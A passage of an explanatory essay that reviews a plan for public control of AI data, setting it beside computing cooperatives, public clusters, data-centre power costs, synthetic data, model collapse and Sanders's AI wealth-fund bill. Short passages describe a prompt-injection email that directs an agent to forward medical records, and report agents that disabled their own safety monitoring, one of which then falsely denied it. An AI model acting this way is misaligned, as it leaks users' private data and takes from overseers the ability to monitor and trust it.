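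On that day Buterin published an essay on how chips are made. According to Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Details Open-Source Chip Design Stack* (2026), an AI-written news summary, he argued that checking a computer's security requires checking the physical chip as well as the software. To demonstrate, he used Yosys and OpenROAD to turn a small multiplier into a layout for a GlobalFoundries factory in Singapore. He also suggested that software developers who learn these tools could design chips for producing zero-knowledge proofs. Such chips might help the plan more than an open rival to Nvidia would, because they could make proofs cheaper.

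Designing one chip for a leading manufacturing process costs several hundred million dollars, by common industry estimates. Buterin's money could pay to design several small security chips for older processes, but not a single AI accelerator.

### How farmers paid for power lines

In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities didn't expect to profit from long lines with few customers. The federal government began lending money for rural lines in 1935. Farmers formed cooperatives, typically paying $5 each to join, and the cooperatives borrowed the rest of the money. From 1944 the loans carried 2% interest and could run for 35 years. By the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had power. Nearly 900 electric cooperatives still operate, serving about 42 million people.

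Each member has one vote for the board, however much electricity they use. If a cooperative takes in $50 million in a year and spends $47 million, it credits the $3 million surplus to its members in proportion to their purchases. A member who bought a ten-thousandth of the power is credited $300. The cooperative usually keeps members' credits for years, often decades, to finance poles and wires before paying them out.

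Members of cooperatives often don't use their votes. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research group that favours local ownership, found in 2016 that turnout in board elections was below 10% at nearly three-quarters of the electric cooperatives it examined. A computing cooperative with millions of members could easily end up controlled by its managers.

Chips also wear out, or at least fall behind, much faster than power lines. Suppose 20 universities borrow $70 million at 2% for a cluster of 1,000 processors, spending half on the processors and half on everything around them. If they could repay the loan over 35 years, each would pay about $140,000 a year. But the chips might be worth replacing after five years, and repaying the loan in that time would cost each university about $743,000 a year, or $14.9 million in total, before electricity and staff. California State University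 alone pays OpenAI $13 million a year, so large university systems could afford a cluster like this.

Cooperatively owned data centres would still have to keep their members. A farmer in an electric cooperative in 1940 had nowhere else to buy power, but a university can switch to a commercial cloud whenever it is cheaper. The remaining members would then have to repay the loan.

### Five human-rights groups and 20 servers

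The Technology Freedom Cooperative, which the writer Cory Doctorow publicised in August 2026, is one of the few computing cooperatives that own their machines. Its five members investigate police violence, disappearances and wrongful convictions. They are the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) in San Francisco, the Invisible Institute in Chicago, Innocence & Justice Louisiana, Data Cívica in Mexico and Kilómetro Cero in Puerto Rico. In HRDAG's *Building the Technology Freedom Cooperative*, research director Patrick Ball writes that his worries grew after the US put sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in February 2025. News agencies then reported that Microsoft had closed the email account of the court's chief prosecutor, which Microsoft disputes.

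Ball described the system in detail in Hendrix's interview *'Technology Freedom Cooperative' To Build Infrastructure for Human Rights and Justice Groups* (2026):

1. Each group copies its files from services such as Google Drive to its own server.
2. Software packs them into bundles of about a gigabyte and computes a digital fingerprint of each file.
3. The group signs the bundle, and the software records a fingerprint of the whole catalogue on the Bitcoin blockchain, which proves that the files existed by that date.
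4. The software encrypts the bundle with a key that only the group holds.
5. Other servers copy it, following shared rules about how many copies to keep and in which places.

By late August the groups had made about 40,000 bundles, or roughly 40 terabytes, and had about 20 servers in the United States, Mexico, Canada and a European country that Ball wouldn't name. In a drill, he rebuilt one group's whole archive from the other servers using only that group's key. The groups that store the copies can't read them, so the cooperative already follows half of the plan's rule that holding data should be separate from using it.

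Doctorow (2026), in *Post-American compute for a post-American Internet*, calls the system a replacement for the large companies' email, storage and document services. In Ball's more modest description, the groups may keep using those services and have the copies in case a company cuts them off. The legal protection is also a little weaker than it sounds, because US federal courts have authority in Puerto Rico, which HRDAG's *The Technology Freedom Cooperative* lists as a separate jurisdiction from the United States.

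The cooperative had three machines for running AI models in August and hoped for five by the end of the year. Its members use open models for jobs such as finding particular officers in thousands of hours of body-camera footage. Ball says training a model would be too expensive. The members control the machines, as in other cooperatives, but much of the money for the hardware came from foundations, chiefly MacArthur, rather than from members. The cooperative doesn't plan to admit more members, because it relies on groups that already trust each other. Ball would rather help others copy it, and the software is open.

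### Cooperatives that rent

Other people are trying to cooperate without buying chips. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, registered a web address for the Inference Cooperative in late September 2026 and had a basic chatbot running within a day or two. Schneider (2026) reasons in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* that answering users' requests needs little money up front because the cost rises with use, so the group buys computing from outside providers. It reached 50 members in about a month, which triggered a new charter that lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss Schneider as manager.

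According to the Inference Cooperative, dues start at $5 a month, and every member gets one vote and $15 of credit. If all 50 members paid the minimum and used their full credit, the cooperative would lose $500 a month. But many members pay $15, and the group says prices will have to change as it grows. Members can choose models that run in protected hardware or on renewable power. The models are mostly other people's work, and Schneider admits that "stolen data and dirty energy" still stain them.

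An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review rejects this approach, arguing that democratic AI "cannot simply rent space on the extraction stack" and that workers and communities must own the infrastructure. Ownership gives more protection against being cut off, but it requires capital, which small cooperatives struggle to find. The Henhouse Computing Cooperative, which wants to offer web hosting, had raised $535 of the $5,000 it needed for legal fees, leased servers and marketing.

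Renting together also gives members some bargaining power, and they can switch suppliers. Schneider has proposed a larger inference cooperative for American academic institutions, and talks about it are still going on. It would fit the plan best of all these projects, because universities already have budgets for AI and records they don't want to send to an AI company.

### Public computers

Governments can raise more money than any of these groups. New York's Empire AI, which Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in 2024, is a consortium of public and private universities that share a computing centre at the University at Buffalo. California's CalCompute is a proposed public cloud that lawmakers included in an AI safety law in 2025. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme that gives researchers computing time.

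| Project | Money | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI | More than $500 million in public and private commitments by 2025 | 288 Nvidia Blackwell processors planned for its second machine | First machine in use since late 2024 |
| CalCompute | None in the law that created it | None | A consortium must report on a design by January 1, 2027 |
| NAIRR | A federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years in 2023 | Time on government machines and companies' clouds | Pilot since January 2024; in 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million for a permanent operating centre |

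Empire AI comes closest to a cooperative, because its members share the machine and govern it together. The NAIRR pilot depends partly on the companies it might be expected to counterbalance, with Nvidia pledging $30 million of support and Microsoft $20 million.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast in February 2026 that it would spend $175–185 billion that year on capital projects, mainly servers and data centres. That is about $490 million a day. New York's commitments over many years equal about one day of that spending, and the full sum the task force wanted for NAIRR equals just over five days.

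Public computers can't compete in training the largest models, but they could do much of the work a university would do under the plan. Statistics on patient records need little computing, and 288 Blackwell processors could run open models for many thousands of people. Training needs more computing, even at a modest scale. The Swiss team that built Apertus used up to 4,096 processors, about 14 times as many, though of an older type.

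### Do data centres raise household bills?

A new data centre can push other customers' bills up or down. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing plants and wires can supply it, that figure falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year on new plants and wires and spreads the cost over all customers, it rises to 11.7 cents.

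Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. But spare capacity has since run short in some places, especially in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. In January 2026 its independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of the cost of the latest three auctions, about 49%, to existing and expected data centres. The auctions cover three years, so the data centres' share is about $115 a year for each resident, although businesses pay part of it directly.

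This is the best evidence that data centres are raising bills, but it applies to only one region. It compares the actual auctions with hypothetical ones that have the same supply of power but no data centres. Prices rose so much partly because new plants were slow to be built, which PJM's critics blame on its long queue for grid connections.

State regulators decide who pays for new wires. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that utilities in seven PJM states spread $4.3 billion of data centre connection costs across all their customers in 2024. Some regulators have since changed the rules, including Ohio's, which now require new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less. After regulators approved this in 2025, requests to connect to AEP Ohio's grid fell from about 30 gigawatts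 to 13, which suggests many of the original requests were speculative. In March 2026, several large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to cover the cost of the power and grid upgrades they need, but state regulators still decide what each customer pays.

Cooperative ownership wouldn't reduce a data centre's electricity use, which depends much more on its size. Empire AI's 288 processors would draw about half a megawatt, as much as roughly 400 homes, while the largest commercial sites need hundreds of megawatts or more. A university cluster could therefore have very little effect on electricity bills, but it wouldn't lower bills for people who live near other data centres.

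## Would control over data give the public control over AI?

A university could own its chips, guard its records and still have no say over the AI models that companies build. Isolarii accepts this limit in the introduction, which says that the plan governs "the inputs and the terms, not the models and not what they produce". Isolarii therefore avoids deciding what a model may output or do, which is probably the most contentious part of AI policy. But this also means that the plan can influence AI companies only if they need something the public can withhold.

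The argument that they do has three premises:

1. AI models depend on data from people and institutions.
2. Those people and institutions can withhold the data.
3. Companies have no good substitute for it.

If all three premises are true, whoever controls the data can set conditions on the AI. Models do depend on human data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest large models on more than 32 trillion tokens, including web pages, computer code and scientific papers, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The other two premises are true of only some kinds of data.

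### What happens if people withhold their data

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways the public can pressure technology companies. People can withhold or delete their data, which the researchers call a data strike. They can also deliberately supply misleading data or give their data to a competitor.

A data strike has to be very large to hurt a company that already has a lot of data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, use a standard formula for how a model's error, L, falls as the amount of training data, D, grows:

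L = B/D^β + E

E is the error that would remain however much data the model had, and B and β are constants. Researchers at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that β is about 0.28. Suppose a leading company has 100 units of data and the people who produced 10 of them withdraw their data. The removable part of the company's error, B/D^β, rises by about 3%. If they give those 10 units to a competitor that has 1 unit, the removable part of its error falls by about 49%.

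The plan might therefore achieve more by giving data to a public model like Apertus than by withholding it from a private one. But the formula assumes that all data is equally useful. If everyone who writes about one rare disease withheld their writing, a model's answers on that disease could get much worse than the formula predicts, though the model would also become less useful to those same people.

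Misleading data can work in smaller amounts. Vincent, Li and their co-authors cite an experiment in which misleading data making up less than 1% of a training set changed a model's classifications. But supplying such data may be illegal, and it would be dangerous in a medical model. A company that detects the data can also delete it, which has the same effect as an ordinary data strike.

None of this takes back data that companies already have or removes it from the models they have trained. Companies can also obtain data second-hand. In their 2025 paper on collective bargaining, Vincent and colleagues point out that AI laboratories try to train on the output of each other's leading models, so a laboratory could benefit from a licensed archive that it never paid for or saw.

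### Do attempts to synthesise data fail?

Isolarii calls data "irreducibly real" and says that attempts to synthesise it in a meaningful way "fail". If that were true, companies would have to keep collecting new human data. Recent accounts of how developers train their models mostly contradict this claim.

The most common way to make synthetic data is rephrasing, in which a small model rewrites a web page as, say, a clear encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens. The company that prepared the data generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 2.1 trillion new tokens from the same kind of process.

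Kang and colleagues tested synthetic text by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on "textbooks" that a model had written from scratch gave notably worse results. Synthetic text therefore seems to work well as a supplement, and best when it stays close to something a person wrote.

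Developers depend less on human text in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks that a program can score. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on only synthetic tasks substantially improved the model's results on three tests of AI agents, while reinforcement learning on only coding and web search did not improve them. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds that technical reports on five leading open models all treat synthetic data, rather than real-world data, as central to reinforcement learning for agents.

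Software can even write good problems. *FrontierSmith* (2026) describes a system that turns programming problems with a single right answer into open-ended ones. After training on these, a model with 9 billion weights scored 10.62 on a test, compared with 5.38 after training on the original problems and 11.17 after training on open-ended problems that people had selected from the test's own collection. However, the system needs existing problems to start from.

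Companies also keep buying and collecting new human material. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia used synthetic legal texts, which in one trial raised a smaller model's score on legal questions from 64.6 to 74.7, but it also gathered 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite a report that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, was in talks in 2025 that would value it at $10 billion. Investors wouldn't consider that price if AI companies no longer needed people.

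### Model collapse

The main scientific support for Isolarii's claim is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reported that training indiscriminately on the output of earlier models causes irreversible defects in the resulting models.

Suppose a model only has to learn the average height of adults, and heights typically vary by 10 centimetres around that average. The first model is trained on 100 real measurements, so its estimate is typically off by 10/√100 = 1 centimetre. It then generates 100 heights, and a second model is trained on those alone. The second model's estimate includes the first one's error plus a new error of its own. Because the errors are independent, their squares add up, so if each later model is trained the same way, the typical error after 100 generations is √100 = 10 centimetres.

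*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that developers keep the old data. If each model in the example is trained on the real measurements plus every height that earlier models generated, each new batch has less influence than the last. The squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65, so the typical error stays below 1.3 centimetres however many generations follow.

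Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight in the research. The 1.3 centimetres would qualify under one that counts any increase in error, but not under another that requires the error to grow without limit. They conclude that the most alarming predictions rely on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data.

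This helps explain why later results seem to conflict. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a simplified type of model, that mixing in real data doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but says that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares of real data don't prevent collapse, but sufficient human data does. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), newly collected real data prevents collapse if it gets enough weight in training.

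In practice, developers keep their real data and screen what they add. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web text to reduce the risk of model collapse. In the most relevant large experiment, Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration from rephrased text but some signs of deterioration from synthetic textbooks, although they tested only one generation of training.

Model collapse therefore gives the public less bargaining power than it first appears to, because companies already have much of the real data that prevents it. New human data matters more for rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues think the danger there is real, since synthetic text tends to lose unusual examples first, and this could particularly harm marginalised groups. For example, a company can't reproduce a hospital's records of an uncommon disease by rewriting web pages.

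### Is a new theorem recompiled data?

Isolarii's description of language models as machines for "recompiling" data has become harder to defend in 2026. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for turning one vector into another, such as rotations and stretches. Stretching a flat sheet horizontally moves most of its points, but points on the central horizontal line stay on that line, so the line is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

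Claude's paper resolves the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Another 2026 result contradicted an assumption in most of the relevant literature. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could solve it in substantially fewer than n² steps for a list of n numbers, and had built many other results on that assumption. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model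 produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. A machine that only rearranged its training text would have been much more likely to repeat the assumption than to refute it.

These results show that a model can produce important knowledge that wasn't in its data, but not that it could have done so without the data. The models learned the definitions and methods of mathematics from people. Per Enflo and Charles Read had also found operators without invariant subspaces, for a broader class of spaces, in the 1970s and 1980s. It is fair to call the models' work "recompiling" only if the word also covers what a human mathematician does after reading Enflo and Read.

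Mathematics is also unusually suited to training without new human data, because a computer can check a proof. Synthetic data can often replace human data for teaching a skill, but it can't replace a record of something that happened. A model can't deduce the result of a patient's blood test, for example. Isolarii's phrase "irreducibly real" fits records like this, and companies mostly need them when a model is in use.

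### An agent that asks for a medical file

AI agents make this need much greater, because they act for particular people and must have information about them. Suppose Rosa asks an agent to book the follow-up appointment her doctor wants and to tell her manager when she'll be away. The simplest setup would give the agent her whole mailbox, calendar and medical file. With the plan's computational warrants, the agent would get only the answers it needs from each source.

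| Task | With full access | With warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Find the doctor's request | Reads 40,000 emails | Gets the clinic's latest message |
| Check what the test requires | Reads 20 years of medical history | Learns "within 14 days, no food for 8 hours before" |
| Choose a time | Reads the whole calendar | Gets three free mornings |
| Tell the manager | Could reveal anything it has read | Knows only about this appointment |

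The difference matters most when something goes wrong. A stranger could send Rosa an email with hidden instructions for any AI agent to forward her medical history. This attack, called prompt injection, sometimes works. With warrants, Rosa's agent would probably never open that email, and if it did, it would have no medical history to forward.

Permissions are also more effective here than they are over training data, because Rosa's file changes with every visit and an old copy soon becomes less useful. But the method works only for narrow tasks. If Rosa asks whether she has forgotten anything important this month, the agent has to read nearly everything. The company running the agent could also require full access, and many people would grant it to save time.

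A hospital system or a state university has a stronger position than Rosa, because an AI company that wants its business needs its records every day. Vincent and colleagues (2025) suggest that groups of data holders could negotiate reporting requirements and limits on what companies build with the data. A university might let an agent use its records only if the company accepts outside audits of the model. Isolarii's "terms" could include such conditions, which would let the plan influence models indirectly. The company could still decline and sell the same model to everyone else.

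### The harms that licensing leaves in place

A model trained entirely on licensed data can still help people do harm. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, which required a model that could imitate official prose. A company could train such a model on licensed newspapers and public records.

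Agents can also exceed their instructions while using data they are authorized to see. The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Paying the people who wrote the training text wouldn't have prevented these incidents.

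Licensing also does little about the concentration of power. In *Democracy should have the keys*, Kornbluh (2026), a former US official who ran the National AI Office, writes that a handful of companies now control the chips, the cloud, the models and the apps. Vincent and colleagues argue that bargaining over information would counteract this by creating other centres of market power. That could work if the sellers were large and well organised. But if every developer has to buy licences, the richest can afford the most, and a small competitor may not be able to afford any.

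*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) argues that payment could even speed up the loss of work. An illustrator might accept a fee for carefully labelled drawings that make a model better at the illustrator's job. Hollywood's writers got further by striking in 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the agreement that followed protected their authorship and their jobs but left open whether studios could train models on their scripts. The writers gained some control over how studios use AI without gaining control over the training data.

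### Limiting what a misaligned system can read

Isolarii has a better answer to the danger from agents than to the other harms. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users didn't intend, can do less damage if it can read less. Banks and shops send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read all of Rosa's messages could take over many of her other accounts, while one that receives only the clinic's latest message couldn't. Security engineers have followed the same principle for decades, giving each program only the access it needs.

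This protection is only as strong as whatever enforces it. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring got past ordinary software controls, as did the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Encryption is harder to get around, because an agent without the key can't read the file even if it takes over the server.

Restricting access to private data also does not prevent harm that an AI system can do with public knowledge. Claude's attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, needed only a published design, mathematics and computing time, so hospitals and universities could not have stopped it by withholding their records.

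## How does the plan compare with other proposals for public control of AI?

Isolarii wants the public to control data. Other proposals would give the public shares in AI companies, build models with public money, or regulate what companies build and sell. Each gives the public power over something different, and a government could adopt several at once.

| Approach | Example | What the public could refuse | Position in December 2026 |
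|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The Plan for Public Intelligence | A use of its records | A memo with no known backer |
| Ownership | Bernie Sanders's bill | A company decision that needs a majority vote | In a Senate committee |
| Ownership | Sam Altman's offer | Unclear | Early talks, reported in July |
| Construction | Moratoria on data centres | A new building | Law in some places |
| Computing and models | Public AI | Reliance on private models | Working, but behind the leading models |
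| Conduct | The EU's AI Act | The sale of a model | In force |

### Sanders's bill: half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on June 18 as S. 4825. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. Under the Senate's text of the bill, AI companies would supply this fund's assets by paying a one-time tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, which would then own half of the company. Someone who had owned 10% would own 5%. The company would pay no cash, so the cost would fall on its existing shareholders, including people with pension savings. Whenever the company later issued shares to employees or investors, it would have to issue the same number to the fund.

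The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days of the bill becoming law, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That deadline looks unrealistic for a company like Google, which uses the same models and data centres for its search engine, advertising and cloud customers.

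A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. With half the votes, it could block anything that needed a majority, but it couldn't pass anything that all the other shareholders opposed. Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that the public would "be able to say no" to harmful projects. Shareholders rarely vote on products, so the fund's seats on company boards would probably matter more. The fund's directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of the other shareholders' profits.

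The commission would be less independent than it sounds. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. A party that held the presidency and both chambers would control both the lists and the choice, although no more than four members could belong to one party. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has weakened similar limits at other agencies since 2020.

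BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since the day Sanders introduced it, when the Senate referred it to its finance committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### Where would the money come from?

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,023 for each of roughly 342 million people. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes that Congress could also spend some of the money on public needs such as housing. That would leave less for direct payments.

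It is harder to see how the fund would get $350 billion in cash every year. The bill says payouts won't require the fund to sell its shares. If it kept them all, it would depend mainly on dividends. The fund's half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, so to provide $350 billion, the companies would have to pay total dividends of $700 billion a year, or 5% of their combined value. Large technology companies usually pay out less than 1% of their market value a year, and young AI developers usually pay nothing. At an average of 0.5%, each American would get about $102 a year.

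The public can have either large payments or lasting control much more easily than both. The commission could push for bigger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest. It could also sell shares, but it would lose votes with every sale.

Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government wouldn't have paid for its shares, but people's payments would still shrink. The bill's example is Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. That dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

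### Altman's 5%

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI said policymakers and companies should work out together who would put in the first money. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". A critic in Tech Policy Press called it a "policymercial".

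Altman approached Sanders privately soon after the senator announced the 50% plan, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Sanders told NPR that Altman "was not enthusiastic" about it.

In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a much smaller stake, 5% of the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same share into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion.

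The table applies Sanders's 5% payout rate to each proposal. The middle row is a hypothetical version of Altman's offer that covers all the companies in Sanders's $14 trillion.

| Public stake | Value | Value per American | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies | $700 billion | $2,050 | $102 |
| 50% of all the companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,023 |

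It is unclear whether the public's shares would carry votes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were very preliminary and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. One possibility was to put the shares in Trump accounts, a federal savings scheme for children. No agreement seems to have followed.

Investors told Axios that the idea looked like a publicity stunt. The timing gives some reason for suspicion, because the news came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from the models it was deciding whether to hold back.

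Government stakes in companies can make money. In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9% of the chip maker Intel by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, although other chip stocks had risen too.

### Is a share of the profits worth having?

Isolarii rejects both proposals because they would let people "profit, marginally, from the expropriation of one's own intellect". On this view, a company that takes someone's work without asking doesn't make up for it by giving them a few shares, because it can keep taking their work.

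"Marginally" is a fair description of $6 a year but a poor one of Sanders's bill, which would pay a family of four about $4,100 a year at the promised rate. Even the pessimistic estimate of $102 per person is far more than most people could expect to earn by licensing their data. Reddit's deal with Google works out to about 60 cents a year per daily user.

Sanders starts from nearly the same complaint as Isolarii. His bill's findings say that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen the creative work of hundreds of millions of people". Shares can compensate people for data that is already inside a model, which a permission system can't do. Equal payments also avoid the need to value each person's data. But the payments would go only to Americans, although the bill credits AI to "humanity's collective intelligence". A Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model would get nothing. Isolarii's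 approach would at least let a Kenyan university set terms for its archive.

Isolarii could make the stronger objection that shareholders benefit when their company gets its data cheaply. If new privacy rights cost AI companies $10 billion a year, the fund's half of the loss would be $5 billion, so a commission trying to protect people's payments might oppose the rights. The bill reserves one of the commission's seven seats for someone with experience in data protection, but the other six members could easily outvote that person.

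The best reply is that the fund's directors could use their votes to press a company to accept outside audits, delay a dangerous model or buy its data through computational warrants. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes for their "civic dividends", beyond any financial return. Isolarii's plan has no comparable way to make an unwilling company take part, and the bill could supply some of that pressure.

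### Moratoria, boycotts and the Vatican

Isolarii also dismisses several remedies that don't involve ownership. Of these, moratoria on data centres deserve the most attention because they can have immediate legal force. A city council that controls planning permission can stop accepting applications, as St. Charles, Missouri, did for a year from August 2025 after residents opposed a large project. A grid operator can have much the same effect by refusing connections. Ireland's operator said in 2022 that it didn't expect to connect new data centres around Dublin before 2028.

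A ban in one place can move construction somewhere else. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and power. When it began accepting proposals again in 2022, it limited new capacity and set stricter efficiency rules. Developers had meanwhile built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Singapore gained more control over its own electricity supply, but not over how much computing AI companies had in the region.

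In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on construction, which would leave companies fewer places to build within the United States. Isolarii objects that halting construction wouldn't change how companies obtain data. This is true, but a moratorium could still help the public bargain. A state could lift one on condition that developers paid for new power lines or set aside computing time for universities. It would have to write the ban carefully, because a broad one could also stop a university from building its own cluster.

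The Palantir boycott is closer to Isolarii's concerns. Palantir sells software that combines and analyses large sets of records, and its customers include immigration enforcement agencies, armies and hospitals. In 2023 NHS England gave a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million to connect hospital data, and campaigners have urged hospitals not to use the system. A successful boycott would remove one supplier, but hospitals would still need another to analyse their records, and they would still need rules about what that supplier could do.

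Isolarii refers to a "moral appeal from the Vatican" but doesn't specify which one. The Vatican argued in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) that AI should complement human intelligence and that people must remain responsible for its use. Such an appeal may influence voters and employees, but companies don't have to follow it.

"Monkey-wrenching" here means sabotaging data centres. Companies can repair the damage or build elsewhere, and an attack could endanger workers and cut off hospitals that depend on the data centres. Violence against executives is wrong whatever it achieves, and it would not end any contract for data.

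### Public AI

Other proposals would have public institutions provide AI themselves. The Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers and advocates, set out this idea in a 2024 white paper, *Public AI*. *Public AI* lists three requirements: everyone can use the system, its operators answer to the public, and the results remain public goods permanently. The third requirement would stop a government from paying for a model and later letting a company take it private. The network has since helped run a public service that lets people use Apertus, the Swiss model.

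Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist unrelated to the senator's bill, proposed a "public option" for AI earlier, in *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023). The phrase comes from American debates about health insurance, and it means that the government competes with private companies but leaves them in business. People who distrust how a company trained its model or what it does with their questions could use the public one.

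Public AI and Isolarii's plan each supply something the other lacks. Isolarii's plan would let a hospital refuse to send its records to an AI company, but the hospital would still need a model. If a public body had published one, the hospital could run it in-house, as the canton of Ticino does with Apertus. Making a model public doesn't determine where its training data should come from, though, since a government can copy websites without asking just as a company can.

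One argument against public AI is that governments can't keep up with private companies. The largest companies spend as much on computing in a few days as public projects struggle to raise over several years. They can also pay leading researchers far more than universities can. Public purchasing is slow, so a computing cluster may be a generation old by the time it opens. Another argument is that elected officials may interfere. A July 2025 executive order required US agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality, and a government that owned a model could impose such a standard on everyone who used it.

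A public model weaker than the leading private ones is good enough for jobs like translating documents, but it can't restrain the companies that own the most powerful systems. Public ownership of those companies, or a law that binds them, would come closer to doing that.

### Had no one proposed this before?

Several organisations have proposed changes to the institutions that look after human thought and put it to use, so Clark's claim in the author's note that "no one has proposed a meaningful reinvention" of them is wrong if taken literally. The Public AI Network had published its white paper two years earlier. In 2020, the RadicalxChange Foundation outlined its Data Freedom Act, which would create new organisations to bargain over people's data. Arizona State University has proposed renewing the land-grant tradition behind many American public universities.

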